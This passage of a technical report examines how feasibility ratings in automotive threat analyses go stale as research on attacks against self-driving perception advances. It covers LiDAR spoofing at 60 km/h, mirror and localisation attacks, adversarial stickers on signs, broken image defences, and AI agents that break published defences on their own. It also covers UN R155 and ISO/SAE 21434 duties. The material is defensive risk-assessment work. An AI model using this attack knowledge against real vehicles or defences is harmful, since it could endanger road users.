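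The tests with a complete driving system used much lower speeds. Under attack, a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system, hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h. Without the attack, it had stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall. The vehicle carried an older sensor and found objects by grouping nearby points, without ML. None of these tests combined road speed, a newer sensor, an ML detector and driving software in control of the car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider a crash at higher speed very likely. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in general because fooling a component need not cause a crash, as Shen and colleagues also found.

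The distances and speeds in this table come from the survey of earlier work by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues:

| Year | Result | Longest range | Fastest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At least 200 relayed points, all behind the attacker's device | 1 m | Stationary |
| 2017 | About 10 controlled points | 5 m | Stationary |
| 2020 | Up to 200 controlled points | 5 m | Stationary |
| 2021 | False points on a moving sensor | 4 m | 0.4 km/h |
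| 2023 | Removal of about 4,000 points | 10 m | 5 km/h |
| 2024 | More than 6,000 controlled points; removal on newer sensors | 10 m | Stationary |
| 2025 | Pedestrian hidden from a car's LiDAR | 110 m | 60 km/h |

The range of LiDAR spoofing attacks grew from 1 metre to at most about 15 metres over nine years, then rose to 110 metres within a single year. An analyst extending the earlier trend would not have expected this increase.

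### Attacks on localisation, and mirrors

A self-driving car also uses LiDAR to work out where it is, by matching each scan against a map or earlier scans. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked this process on a ground robot and shifted its estimated position by 2.8 to 8.4 metres, depending on the attack and the matching algorithm. On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres is enough for a car to touch the lane line. The robot used an older sensor and had neither satellite navigation nor an inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's own movement. In simulation, attacking at a carefully chosen site produced errors more than 12 times larger than attacking at random sites. The attack was less effective in places with many buildings, which gave the algorithm enough undisturbed points to match.

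In March 2026, about a year later, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame that limitation in *D-SLAMSpoof* by moving the false points back and forth instead of leaving them in one place. In simulated drives, the share of attacks that caused an error of at least 3 metres rose from 22.8% to 87.2%. Indoor attacks on a real VLP-16 succeeded almost every time. However, the attacker must know the sensor's scan pattern, and the researchers expect newer sensors to limit the attack. They also built a defence that compares the LiDAR position with inertial measurements. In simulation, it detected 97% of the position errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

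These papers add a threat scenario to a TARA in which the vehicle loses its correct position, but they do not change the feasibility rating for hiding a pedestrian. A manufacturer that searches only for attacks on object detection would miss these papers.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a cheaper attack that uses ordinary mirrors to redirect the sensor's own beams, making objects appear or disappear without any electronics. The paper reports measurements of the mirrors' effect and a test of that effect on Autoware in a simulator. If the attack also works on a real car, the equipment score for this attack path would be zero.

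Experts still disagree about how practical laser attacks on moving vehicles are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware inside the sensor, describes spoofing from outside the sensor as hard to sustain against moving platforms. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing detectors, treats a roadside attacker as realistic and assumes the attacker needs only public scan patterns, not access to the model. The 2025 field test supports the view in *ATLAS*, but only for a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height.

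### The same attack scored at three dates

The scores below are an illustration, and none of the researchers cited here assigned them. They apply to an attack in which a stranger at the roadside hides a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h. The car relies on LiDAR alone to detect pedestrians, and its sensor randomises its timing but has no fingerprinting. The impact is severe. At each date, the attacker starts from the research published by then.

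| Date | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 19 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 38 | Very low | 2 |
| March 2024 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36 | Very low | 2 |
| December 2026 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium | 4 |

In 2020, the best published removal attack had hidden a small metal plate for a few seconds, so the only plausible level for elapsed time is more than six months. By March 2024, removal worked on newer sensors and attackers lacked only the aiming. The level for that date, up to six months, is a guess based on the full result appearing a year later. Since 2025, attackers have been able to follow a published demonstration and may need only a month to rebuild it.

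**Expertise.** Until 2025, the attack required multiple experts because the attacker had to solve problems in optics, electronics and tracking. A single expert can now work from the publications. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues released their code and hardware designs, but nobody has published a finished tool that a proficient attacker could operate.

**Knowledge of the item.** This is public throughout, because the attacker can buy the same sensor and doesn't need the detector's weights.

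The **window of opportunity** is moderate at all three dates because the attacker needs a clear view of the road for several seconds but never touches the car. The shorter range in earlier years is already counted under elapsed time, since the attacker would have had to improve it.

**Equipment.** Before 2025, nobody had shown a device that could follow a car at road speed, so the attacker needed bespoke equipment. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built one entirely from parts on general sale, for about $2,300 plus about $11,400 of laboratory instruments and a laptop. That fits the specialized level, although an analyst who counts the assembly work could keep the bespoke level, which would make the sum 21 and the feasibility low.

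The 2026 rating depends mostly on the one-month estimate for elapsed time. One group of researchers from two universities produced the 60 km/h result, and outsiders might need longer to repeat it. If they need up to six months, the sum is 31 and the rating stays very low. The rating also stays very low if the car has cameras and radar that the attacker must deceive too. No published test covers that step, so the elapsed time score remains 19 and the sum is 33.

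On these assumptions, a "very low" rating from 2020 was reasonable at the time but is now two levels too low for a car still on the road. A rating from March 2024 became outdated within a year.

Some early feasibility ratings for ghost cars were too high. An analyst in 2020 who took the roadside scenario of Sun and colleagues at face value might have chosen up to a month (4), expert (6), public information (0), a moderate window (4) and specialized equipment (4), for a sum of 18 and a medium rating. The nine-sensor study showed that this rating was wrong for a car with random pulse timing. The attacker would first have to find a way to predict the pulses, which suggests more than six months (19) and multiple experts (8), for a sum of 35 and a very low rating. The analyst's mistake would have been to generalise from one sensor model. Zhang, Luo and colleagues likewise consider ghost objects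 within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors, but they describe an easier variant in which a ghost farther away moves so that the car predicts a collision and brakes.

### When a new sensor justifies a lower rating

Most of the changes in this record favour the attacker, but a better sensor can lower a rating. If the maker of the car in the table switches to a fingerprinted LiDAR, the attacker has to make the modified removal attack work at braking distance, which nobody has shown on the road. If this takes up to six months (a value of 17) and the other values for 2026 stay the same, the sum rises from 18 to 31 and the feasibility falls from medium to very low. The lower rating applies only to cars built with the new sensor.

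The maker should record why it lowered the rating, because the reason may not last. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute their poor results at short distances mainly to their device missing some of the LiDAR's pulses, and they suggest two remedies. If someone publishes a remedy that works, elapsed time could drop to 4 points again, and the sum to 18. The XT32 shows how quickly this can happen. The nine-sensor study reported no crashes with that sensor in 2024, and the same year researchers from the same two universities presented a preliminary version of their way around fingerprinting at a workshop.

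Sensor makers cannot simply add more complex fingerprints, because eye safety limits the total laser power. A sensor that sends N pulses per measurement has to make each one N times weaker. According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, its range then shrinks to roughly 1/√N of the original, so four pulses would halve it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) instead proposes recovering the hidden scene from the receiver's raw signal. Most commercial LiDARs do not give access to that signal, as Nagata and colleagues point out, so this defence would also need new hardware.

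The feasibility rating still depends on the easiest remaining attack, which for a new sensor could be the mirror attack. Random timing and fingerprints help a LiDAR reject foreign pulses, but a mirror returns the sensor's own pulses, with the correct timing and fingerprint. A maker that lowers its rating because of a new sensor should therefore check the mirror attack separately.

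## Camera attacks, broken defences and automated attack research

Attacks on image models are older than attacks on LiDAR, but researchers developed most of them on models they had trained themselves, so an analyst has to check whether each result also holds for a car on sale. A camera rating can also become outdated because a defence that justified a low rating has failed, or because AI agents have begun to do parts of the attacker's work.

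### From altered pixels to altered signs

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples with changes too subtle for a person to see. *MANI-Pure* (2025), a paper on image defences, recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to compute them a year later. Their method uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the model's error the most, then takes one step in that direction. In 2017, Madry and colleagues repeated the step many times, and their version became a standard test of robustness. All these attacks change the image file itself, which someone at the roadside cannot do.

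In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign to attack classifiers they had built themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers treated the car's model as a black box and printed speed limit signs with alterations that a person would have trouble noticing. These signs consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions. Analysts could no longer rate the attack's feasibility very low on the grounds that it had only worked in a laboratory. However, the researchers had fooled only one commercial system, and other makers' cars might behave differently.

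### Sign attacks on commercial systems

Wang and colleagues ran the first large-scale tests of attacks on sign recognition in cars on sale, and presented the results at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They tested hiding attacks, which make a car miss a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it report a sign that isn't there. Some attacks worked 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular system but usually failed elsewhere. The overall success rate was much lower than the team had expected.

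The team found that one likely reason is spatial memorisation, its name for a design common in commercial systems. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign for that place, even if the camera loses it a moment later. Academic tests usually measure the share of video frames in which the model fails, which is a poor guide to how an attack would affect a car that stores signs this way.

A simplified calculation shows how much the memory matters. Suppose the car gets n independent looks at a sign as it approaches, and the attack fools it each time with probability p. To hide the sign, the attack must work every time, which has probability pⁿ. If p = 0.9 and n = 10, that is 35%. To make the car report a fake sign, the attack needs to work only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor attack with p = 0.1 succeeds 65% of the time over ten looks. The true figures will differ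 because consecutive video frames resemble each other and a real system may require several detections before it accepts a sign, but the memory still makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier.

The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues failed in about 15% of video frames, and a car that stores the signs it detects might have registered the stop sign in one of those frames. Wang and colleagues designed new measures of attack success that account for this memory and used them to re-examine existing attacks. They made seven observations, some of which contradict claims in the earlier papers.

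A maker whose sign reader has such a memory can therefore justify a lower feasibility rating for a hidden stop sign. It cannot use the same argument for a fake sign, and may have to rate that attack path higher. The lower rating also depends on software that the maker could change, for example because remembered signs cause false warnings at roadworks. Researchers had developed the tested attacks on academic models. An attacker who knows about the memory can look for a pattern that works during the whole approach, and the 2025 result is not evidence that no such pattern exists.

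Two members of the team, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, have since worked with other researchers on the more promising side of the problem. Their paper, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, is about patterns that look harmless to people but that a sign recognition system mistakes for a real sign.

### New camera attacks in 2026

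*Dynamic Deception* (February 2026) describes pedestrians who wear T-shirts printed with a pattern that a car's detector mistakes for a stop sign. Several pedestrians standing together make the attack stronger, and they can switch it off by walking apart. A T-shirt costs little and nobody has to touch a sign, so the window of opportunity is easier than for stickers. In several tests, however, the model detected many stop signs but the car did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

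*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of the victim and steers the victim's car towards a chosen destination by showing selected patterns on the back of the lead vehicle. The lead vehicle tracks its own position by satellite, estimates the victim's position and adjusts its driving. It also obeys traffic lights so that both cars stay within the rules. The attack worked in simulation and on a physical platform. For a TARA, this is mainly a new threat scenario, since few analysts will have listed a car being led where an attacker wants it to go as a possible outcome.

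Some newer cars use a single network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against four such planners on recorded driving data. On one recorded drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four. Over the whole dataset, one planner's collision rate under attack stayed at or below 3.7%. A random texture, included for comparison, scored between 42% and 55% on the whole dataset by the paper's measure of attack success, although it caused no systematic harm. An analyst who copied a success rate from this literature without checking the comparison could easily raise a rating for no reason.

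For conventional driving software, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites another case in which attacks on a component did not affect the complete system, even though the detector missed its target more than 70% of the time. It also cites an attack that did affect the complete system, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

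### Defences that looked stronger than they were

A maker can lower a feasibility rating by adding a defence, but the lower rating is only as reliable as the test of that defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that published robustness figures from such tests are systematically inflated, because systems prove weaker whenever someone builds a stronger attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported the best-known failures in *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). Many defences of the time only hid the gradient that attackers use to find adversarial examples, and the examples themselves remained. Some defences, for instance, added random noise to every image or included a processing step without a usable gradient. The standard attack then searched in useless directions and found nothing, so the defences looked robust. Attackers could defeat the noise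 by averaging the gradient over many random runs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists eight defences broken in the 2018 paper, and more than thirty published defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

The tests have improved since then. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses it to test every entry. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ranking lists 98 models for its most popular setting alone. A maker might reasonably think that a good AutoAttack score is enough to show that its model is robust.

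It didn't for "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from August 2024 that combines a classifier's intermediate results at several noisy resolutions. Three months later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it with known techniques, adding them one after the other. These are their results on 100 small photographs from a standard dataset:

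| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 54.0% |
| Same, computed on a copy without the defence's voting rule | 32.6% |
| Same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| Same, with more steps and another error measure | 11.3% |

This is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and builds the attack around it. Zhang and colleagues remark that breaking a defence no longer seems to require new research ideas, only careful use of existing ones. In Annex G terms, the work still needs an expert, but there is little reason to assume it takes the expert more than six months.

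The first version of their report also contained an error. A bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the rules allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the two researchers who had proposed the defence, found the bug, but the corrected attack still broke the defence. A maker that raises a feasibility rating on the day a break appears risks rating the attack too high, the opposite of the risk in trusting a defence too early.

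Other defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier. In diffusion-based purification, an image generator adds noise to the picture and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. AutoAttack works poorly against this process, as *DiffAttack* (2023) explained when it introduced a tailored attack. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues released a stronger one called DiffBreak. In the tests reported in *TARO* (2026), two purification defences classified 0.0% of images correctly under DiffBreak, while the paper's new defence did much better. The new defence may last, but one good result is not enough to show that. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises an earlier team for testing its improved purifier only against the attack that had broken the previous one.

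An attacker may not need to know which purifier the maker chose. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that an attack built on one purifier also worked on others in the same family. Keeping the choice secret would then add few points for knowledge of the item.

Simple clean-up steps do worse. In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two of them, JPEG compression and added noise, as defences for AI agents that read web pages. With compression, the agent was right on 40% of attacked pages when the attacker didn't know about the defence and on 8.3% when the attacker did. With noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used 60 shop pages rather than road scenes, but a camera system could use either step as a simple defence.

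### What has held up, and for which attack

Zhang and colleagues write that defences relying on experiments for their evidence have all eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. This training gives only partial protection. In measurements reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one of the RobustBench models classified 79.1% of ordinary photographs correctly and 53.1% under AutoAttack.

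Those figures apply to an attacker who may change every pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. A sticker covers only a small part of the image but can change the pixels there completely. A RobustBench score is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model resists stickers.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against 94 kinds of patch placed on objects, using detectors that look for people. Detectors were scored by average precision, which reaches 100 when a detector finds every person and reports nothing else. The patches lowered the average score to 31, and the three best defences raised it to about 76.

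The ranking changed when the attacker knew the defence. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, a defence that looks for the outline of a patch. NutNet had the best overall score but was more vulnerable to these attacks than a much weaker defence that uses a random process. Zmask and Jedi remained fairly robust because they look for properties that a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

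PAD also held up against adaptive attacks, but it needed about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. It did less well on photographs of printed patches because it sometimes identified people as patches and erased them. No defence was best on every measure, and an analyst could have justified quite different ratings by choosing a different column of the results.

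Zheng and colleagues also found that retraining SAC on their larger collection of patches would help the defender. In a test on a kind of patch that the collection did not include, the detector's score rose from 4 to 71. The patches were fixed in advance, though, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do against the retrained version.

A recent sign-reading defence has the same gap, since the researchers left testing against attackers with direct access to the defended model to future work. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a large image-and-text model to train a smaller sign classifier. The researchers stuck two printed bars on a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the defended versions did so in 12 of 16. The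 longest distance was 4.58 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

If a maker adopts this defence and lowers the attack feasibility rating, it needs to record the date and the specific test that justified the change, and that test has to match the attack path. The entry could read: "12 of 16 photographs correct, two printed bars over 19% of the sign, up to 4.58 metres, attack not adapted to the defence, August 2026." An engineer reading this in 2029 could see that a published adaptive attack removes the basis for the lower rating. If the entry said only "Robust classifier installed", nobody could later tell what would disprove it.

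### AI agents as attackers

Adapting an attack to a defence used to be work for a small number of specialists. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) can do it alone. They started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to arXiv in ten years and narrowed them down to 46 papers on image defences whose code they could still run. These papers provided 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises.

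The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its normal value. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. Another agent broke 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A run took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, and the language model cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

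Most failures happened before the attack itself began. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained a gradient for 22 of them. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack worked on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. This may protect an old car's software for a while, but the protection comes from a weakness in the agents rather than from the defences.

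The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single newer model broke 30% of the real defences and the best combination of agents broke 37%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are best treated as a lower limit. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger attacks bypass existing defences, and *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents have improved on human-designed attack algorithms.

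Automation can lower the expertise and elapsed time in a feasibility rating. If an agent can adapt a published attack to a new defence over a weekend instead of months, the person running the agent may only need to be proficient. An analyst who still scores this step as several months for an expert should have a specific reason, such as a recent failed attempt with a current model.

The other three factors change much less. The agents in the benchmark had the complete source code. Carmakers don't publish theirs, so the points for knowledge of the item remain until someone extracts the model. A person still has to put the sticker on the sign or place the device beside the road, so the window of opportunity and the price of any special equipment stay the same. An attack path that needs confidential information (7 points) and a moderate window (4) keeps those 11 points even when an agent does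 all the programming.

Agents also work best when a computer can check every attempt immediately, as in the benchmark. A physical attack on a complete car has to be tried on a road, where one attempt can take an afternoon. An attacker could do most of the search in a simulator, but would still have to bridge the gap between component and vehicle at the end. The elapsed time for that last part should fall more slowly than for the digital part, so analysts would do well to estimate the two separately before choosing a level.

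### How often ratings would have gone up or down

By a rough count, seven of the camera and defence results would have raised a feasibility rating and three would have lowered one. This assumes that the maker had relied on what was known before each result.

| Effect on the rating | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raised (7) | Stickers on a real sign; altered signs against a commercial system; breaks of the 2024 ensemble defence, of diffusion-based purification, of simple clean-up steps and of several patch defences; AI agents that break published defences |
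| Lowered (3) | Low success of published attacks on commercial sign systems; missed detections without effect on the complete driving system; patch defence retrained on more varied data |
| No change yet (5) | T-shirt patches; patches against planners on recorded data; hijacking by a lead vehicle, which is a new threat scenario; two new defences that still need independent adaptive tests |

Five of the seven increases concern defences, so they would have affected only makers that had given credit for a defence in their ratings. For other makers, two findings raise the rating and two lower it. The increases date from the 2010s, when researchers first carried out the attack in the physical world, and the reductions came later, when they tested complete systems.

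The count probably exaggerates the share of results that raise a rating, since failed attacks are seldom published. The results that lower a rating also apply more narrowly than those that raise one. Spatial memorisation helps defend against attacks that hide signs but makes it easier to fake them, and a missed detection that was harmless in one driving system may be dangerous in another. Tests on real vehicles don't always favour the maker either, since it was a road test at 60 km/h that raised the rating for LiDAR attacks.

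## What regulations and standards require after approval

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to keep their risk assessments current for as long as any car of an approved type is on the road. It does not define "current" or mention machine learning. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the work in more detail, but also leaves carmakers to decide when to reassess a rating.

### The duties in UN Regulation No. 155

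Where the regulation applies, an authority must approve each new type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The EU applied the regulation to new types from July 2022 and to existing types from July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from VCA, the UK's approval authority. VCA calls the regulation audit-based. VCA staff assess the maker's management system and interview the people involved, which is very different from how conventional vehicle regulations work.

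The maker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the set of company processes for handling such risks. Only then can it apply for approval of a vehicle type. Most of the duties that continue after approval belong to the CSMS. The paragraph numbers below come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which includes all amendments up to January 2025:

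| Paragraph | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| 7.2.2.2(f) | Have processes that keep the risk assessment current |
| 7.2.2.2(g) | Have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to check whether security measures still work against new ones |
| 7.2.2.3 | Have processes that ensure mitigation "within a reasonable timeframe" where a threat or vulnerability requires a response |
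| 7.2.2.4 | Monitor continually, include vehicles after first registration, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs |
| 7.4.1 | Report the results of monitoring at least once a year, and confirm that the security measures are still effective |
| 6.7 and 6.10 | Renew the CSMS certificate, which is valid for at most three years |

Paragraphs 7.2.2.2 to 7.2.2.4 require a maker to have working processes. An authority could treat one outdated rating as a sign that the maker's process for updating its assessment works badly, but that rating alone does not prove that the maker lacks such a process.

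The duty to mitigate within a reasonable time depends on the ratings, because it covers only threats that require a response, which the maker identifies using its own risk categories. If a LiDAR attack still has its very low feasibility rating from 2020, its risk value is only 2 even when the impact is severe. Under the common threshold of 3, the maker would conclude that no response is required, so no deadline would apply.

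An outdated rating can also affect testing. Paragraph 5.1.2 directs an authority testing a vehicle before approval to concentrate on the risks that the maker's assessment rates as high. The authority is therefore less likely to test a risk that the maker has underestimated.

An authority can order the maker to fix security measures that no longer work (7.4.2). If the maker's reporting or response is insufficient, the authority can withdraw its CSMS certificate, and the maker may then also lose approval for its vehicle types (6.11).

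### How long the duties last

The CSMS must cover development, production and the post-production phase, which under paragraph 2.7 ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. At the American scrappage rate, some cars of a popular type would still be running more than 20 years after production ended.

Paragraph 3.3 requires the authority and the maker to keep the approval documents available for at least 10 years after production ends. If the maker discarded the points behind its ratings after that period, it would still have to keep the assessment current, but its engineers would have to rate every attack path from scratch.

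Approval authorities themselves have doubts about what legal duties apply after production ends. In May 2026, Germany asked the UN working party responsible for the regulation to clarify the legal basis for such duties, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Germany also asked what happens to safety duties when a manufacturer goes out of business. Its request mentioned UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance, which requires yearly reports on a system's operation only until production stops.

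### Clauses 8, 13 and 14 of ISO/SAE 21434

The standard is voluntary, but makers can use it as evidence that they comply with the regulation, and VCA considers the two easy to map onto each other. It applies only to systems whose development or modification began after its publication in August 2021. ISO/SAE label each provision as a requirement (RQ), a recommendation (RC) or a permission (PM). An unofficial transcription, *ISO SAE 21434-2021 要求、建议、允许(RQ、RC、PM)整理*, gives these provisions for the period after development:

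| Clause | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 8, continual cybersecurity activities | Select sources of information (RQ-08-01); define criteria for sorting it (08-02); collect and sort it (08-03); look for weaknesses (08-04); analyse which of them are vulnerabilities (08-05); give reasons where one is not (08-06); assess and treat the risk from each vulnerability, or eliminate it (08-07); start incident response if the treatment calls for it (08-08) |
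| 13, operations and maintenance | Write a response plan for each incident (RQ-13-01); carry it out (13-02); develop updates in line with the standard (13-03) |
| 14, end of cybersecurity support and decommissioning | Have a procedure for telling customers that support is ending (RQ-14-01); make the security requirements for decommissioning available (14-02) |

All 13 provisions are requirements. The most relevant recommendation, in clause 5, is that makers be able to recreate a suitable environment for dealing with incidents (RC-05-15). The standard does require makers to keep the configuration information until support ends (RQ-05-12). To test whether an attack that appears in 2030 works on a detector from 2023, engineers need the old model, the software around it and probably the original sensor. A maker that ignores the recommendation may have to guess how a new attack affects an old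 model.

The standard's clearest instruction to keep the TARA accurate is RQ-06-09, which requires the maker to maintain the documents named in its cybersecurity plan only until it releases the product from development. After that, the main requirement is RQ-08-07, which covers vulnerabilities but doesn't mention existing ratings. The maker clearly has to assess a new vulnerability revealed in a paper, but if someone releases a tool that makes a known attack easier, the maker could argue that it has already dealt with that vulnerability. The argument is weak, because RQ-08-07 requires that no unreasonable risk remain, and the tool has increased the risk.

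The duty is more definite when a maker reuses a component in a new car, because the maker must carry out a reuse analysis if there is new information about the component, even if the component itself is unchanged (RQ-06-15). The analysis must cover the effect on earlier assumptions and cybersecurity claims (RQ-06-16). An old object detector should therefore be reanalysed whenever it goes into a new car model, but this does not help cars already sold.

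PM-06-08 lets makers skip the standard's requirements on the security concept, product development and validation for threats with a risk value of 1, such as an attack with major impact and very low feasibility. If research later raises the feasibility to medium, the risk value becomes 3, and the maker may have no security design or test results for that threat.

Clause 14 sets no minimum period of support. A supplier can stop supporting a detector as long as it has a procedure for telling the carmaker, whose own duties under Regulation 155 continue. The contract between them must define when support ends (RQ-07-04), so the carmaker can negotiate for a longer period before it buys the part.

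### Whether these texts cover attacks on ML

The definitions in Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 are broad enough to cover attacks on machine learning. Regulation 155 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. This includes a sticker on a stop sign. In ISO/SAE 21434, a weakness can be a characteristic as well as a defect, so a sign classifier that a sticker can fool has a weakness even if its software contains no bug.

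Annex 5 of the regulation lists the threats that every maker must consider, with mitigations for each. It has no entry for machine learning or adversarial inputs. The closest entries fit poorly:

| Entry | Threat | Listed mitigation | Use against ML attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofed messages, such as those from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Verify that messages are authentic and intact | A car cannot authenticate a road sign or a laser pulse this way |
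| 6.1 | Information from an unreliable or untrusted source | The same | The description could fit an altered sign, but the entry concerns communication channels |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | The description could fit LiDAR spoofing, but the mitigation would not stop it |
| 32.1 | Manipulation of what a sensor measures, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The description is the closest match, but a roadside attacker needs no access to the car |

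A more useful mitigation, suggested under entry 20.3 on attempts to get around monitoring systems, is to compare data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors. A car does this when it checks its LiDAR against a camera and radar. Annex 5 also covers some of the preparation for an ML attack. Entry 19.1, on extracting proprietary software from a vehicle, could include stealing a model, and entry 27.1, on parts engineered to enable an attack, could include a model with a hidden backdoor.

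The general wording covers adversarial inputs. Paragraph 7.2.2.2(b) requires makers to consider "other relevant threats", and paragraph 7.3.3 requires an exhaustive assessment that includes "any other relevant risk". If a listed mitigation is unsuitable or insufficient, the maker must find another appropriate one (7.3.4). Attacks on commercial sign readers and on the LiDAR of a moving car have been published, so a maker that relies on these sensors would struggle to argue that such threats are irrelevant.

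Enforcement is still harder because Annex 5 does not list adversarial inputs. Under paragraph 5.1.3, failure to consider the Annex 5 threats is a reason to refuse approval, so an auditor can check each one. If a manufacturer has ignored adversarial patches, the auditor has to know about them and argue that the assessment was not exhaustive.

The monitoring duty in paragraph 7.2.2.4 also suits other attacks better than attacks on ML. A forged message inside the car may leave a trace in the logs. When a sticker fools a classifier, the software runs normally but records the wrong sign, so the maker may need the camera image to discover the attack. Collecting images from customers' cars raises privacy concerns, and the same paragraph requires makers to respect privacy. Makers will probably learn more about attacks on ML components from published research than from their own fleets.

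### What an auditor accepts as "current"

Neither the regulation nor the standard sets an interval for re-rating. The regulation's fixed periods, one year for reports and three years for the certificate, apply to the maker's processes as a whole. They are also long compared with the pace of research, as the LiDAR example showed.

Italy has published the criteria that its auditors use, in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). They draw on the UN's own interpretation document, so other authorities may well ask similar questions. For 8 of the 14 requirements on the checklist, the criteria list signs of failure and conditions for fulfilment. For the others, including the last two in this table, they give only the aim and, in most cases, examples of suitable evidence:

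| Requirement | Signs of failure | What the maker should show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the assessment current, 7.2.2.2(f) | No process requires updates | New assessments after significant events, including a change in the threat; updates in response to new threat information |
| Monitor and check effectiveness, 7.2.2.2(g) | No source of threat intelligence; no monitoring staff, or staff without the right skills | Investigation of outside alerts; processes for judging whether measures are still effective; response plans tested in exercises |
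| Respond in reasonable time, 7.2.2.3 | None listed | Deadlines that follow from the risk category, with reasons, for both the decision and the fix |
| Monitor continually, 7.2.2.4 | None listed | Monitoring of all registered vehicles, plus other sources such as social media |

A maker can therefore meet the criteria by making updates in response to events, without a fixed schedule. The Italian criteria suggest using conferences to keep the assessment current, which is a suitable way to follow attacks on ML. They also count treating risk assessment as a one-off activity as a failure.

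The criteria for security testing under 7.2.2.2(e) are stricter than the regulation's wording. Makers should confirm that security measures remain effective until every vehicle that needs them reaches the end of its life. Makers fail the criteria if they take a vendor's claims at face value or assume that a measure works because nobody has reported a problem. An auditor could cite both grounds against a maker that bought a defence against adversarial patches that nobody has tested with adaptive attacks.

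The lifecycle guidance under 7.2.2.1 is more lenient. It allows a CSMS to include procedures for ending support for a vehicle type, possibly by disconnecting functions that the law does not require. It does not explain how this fits with monitoring and keeping the risk assessment current until no vehicles of that type remain.

Auditors score each of the 14 requirements 2, 1 or 0. A maker passes with an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros. It fails with any zero or an average below 1.4. A result in between leads to corrections and another audit. A maker that scores 1 for keeping its assessment current and 2 for everything else averages 27/14 = 1.93 and passes. It could score 1 on four requirements and still pass with an average of 24/14 = 1.71.

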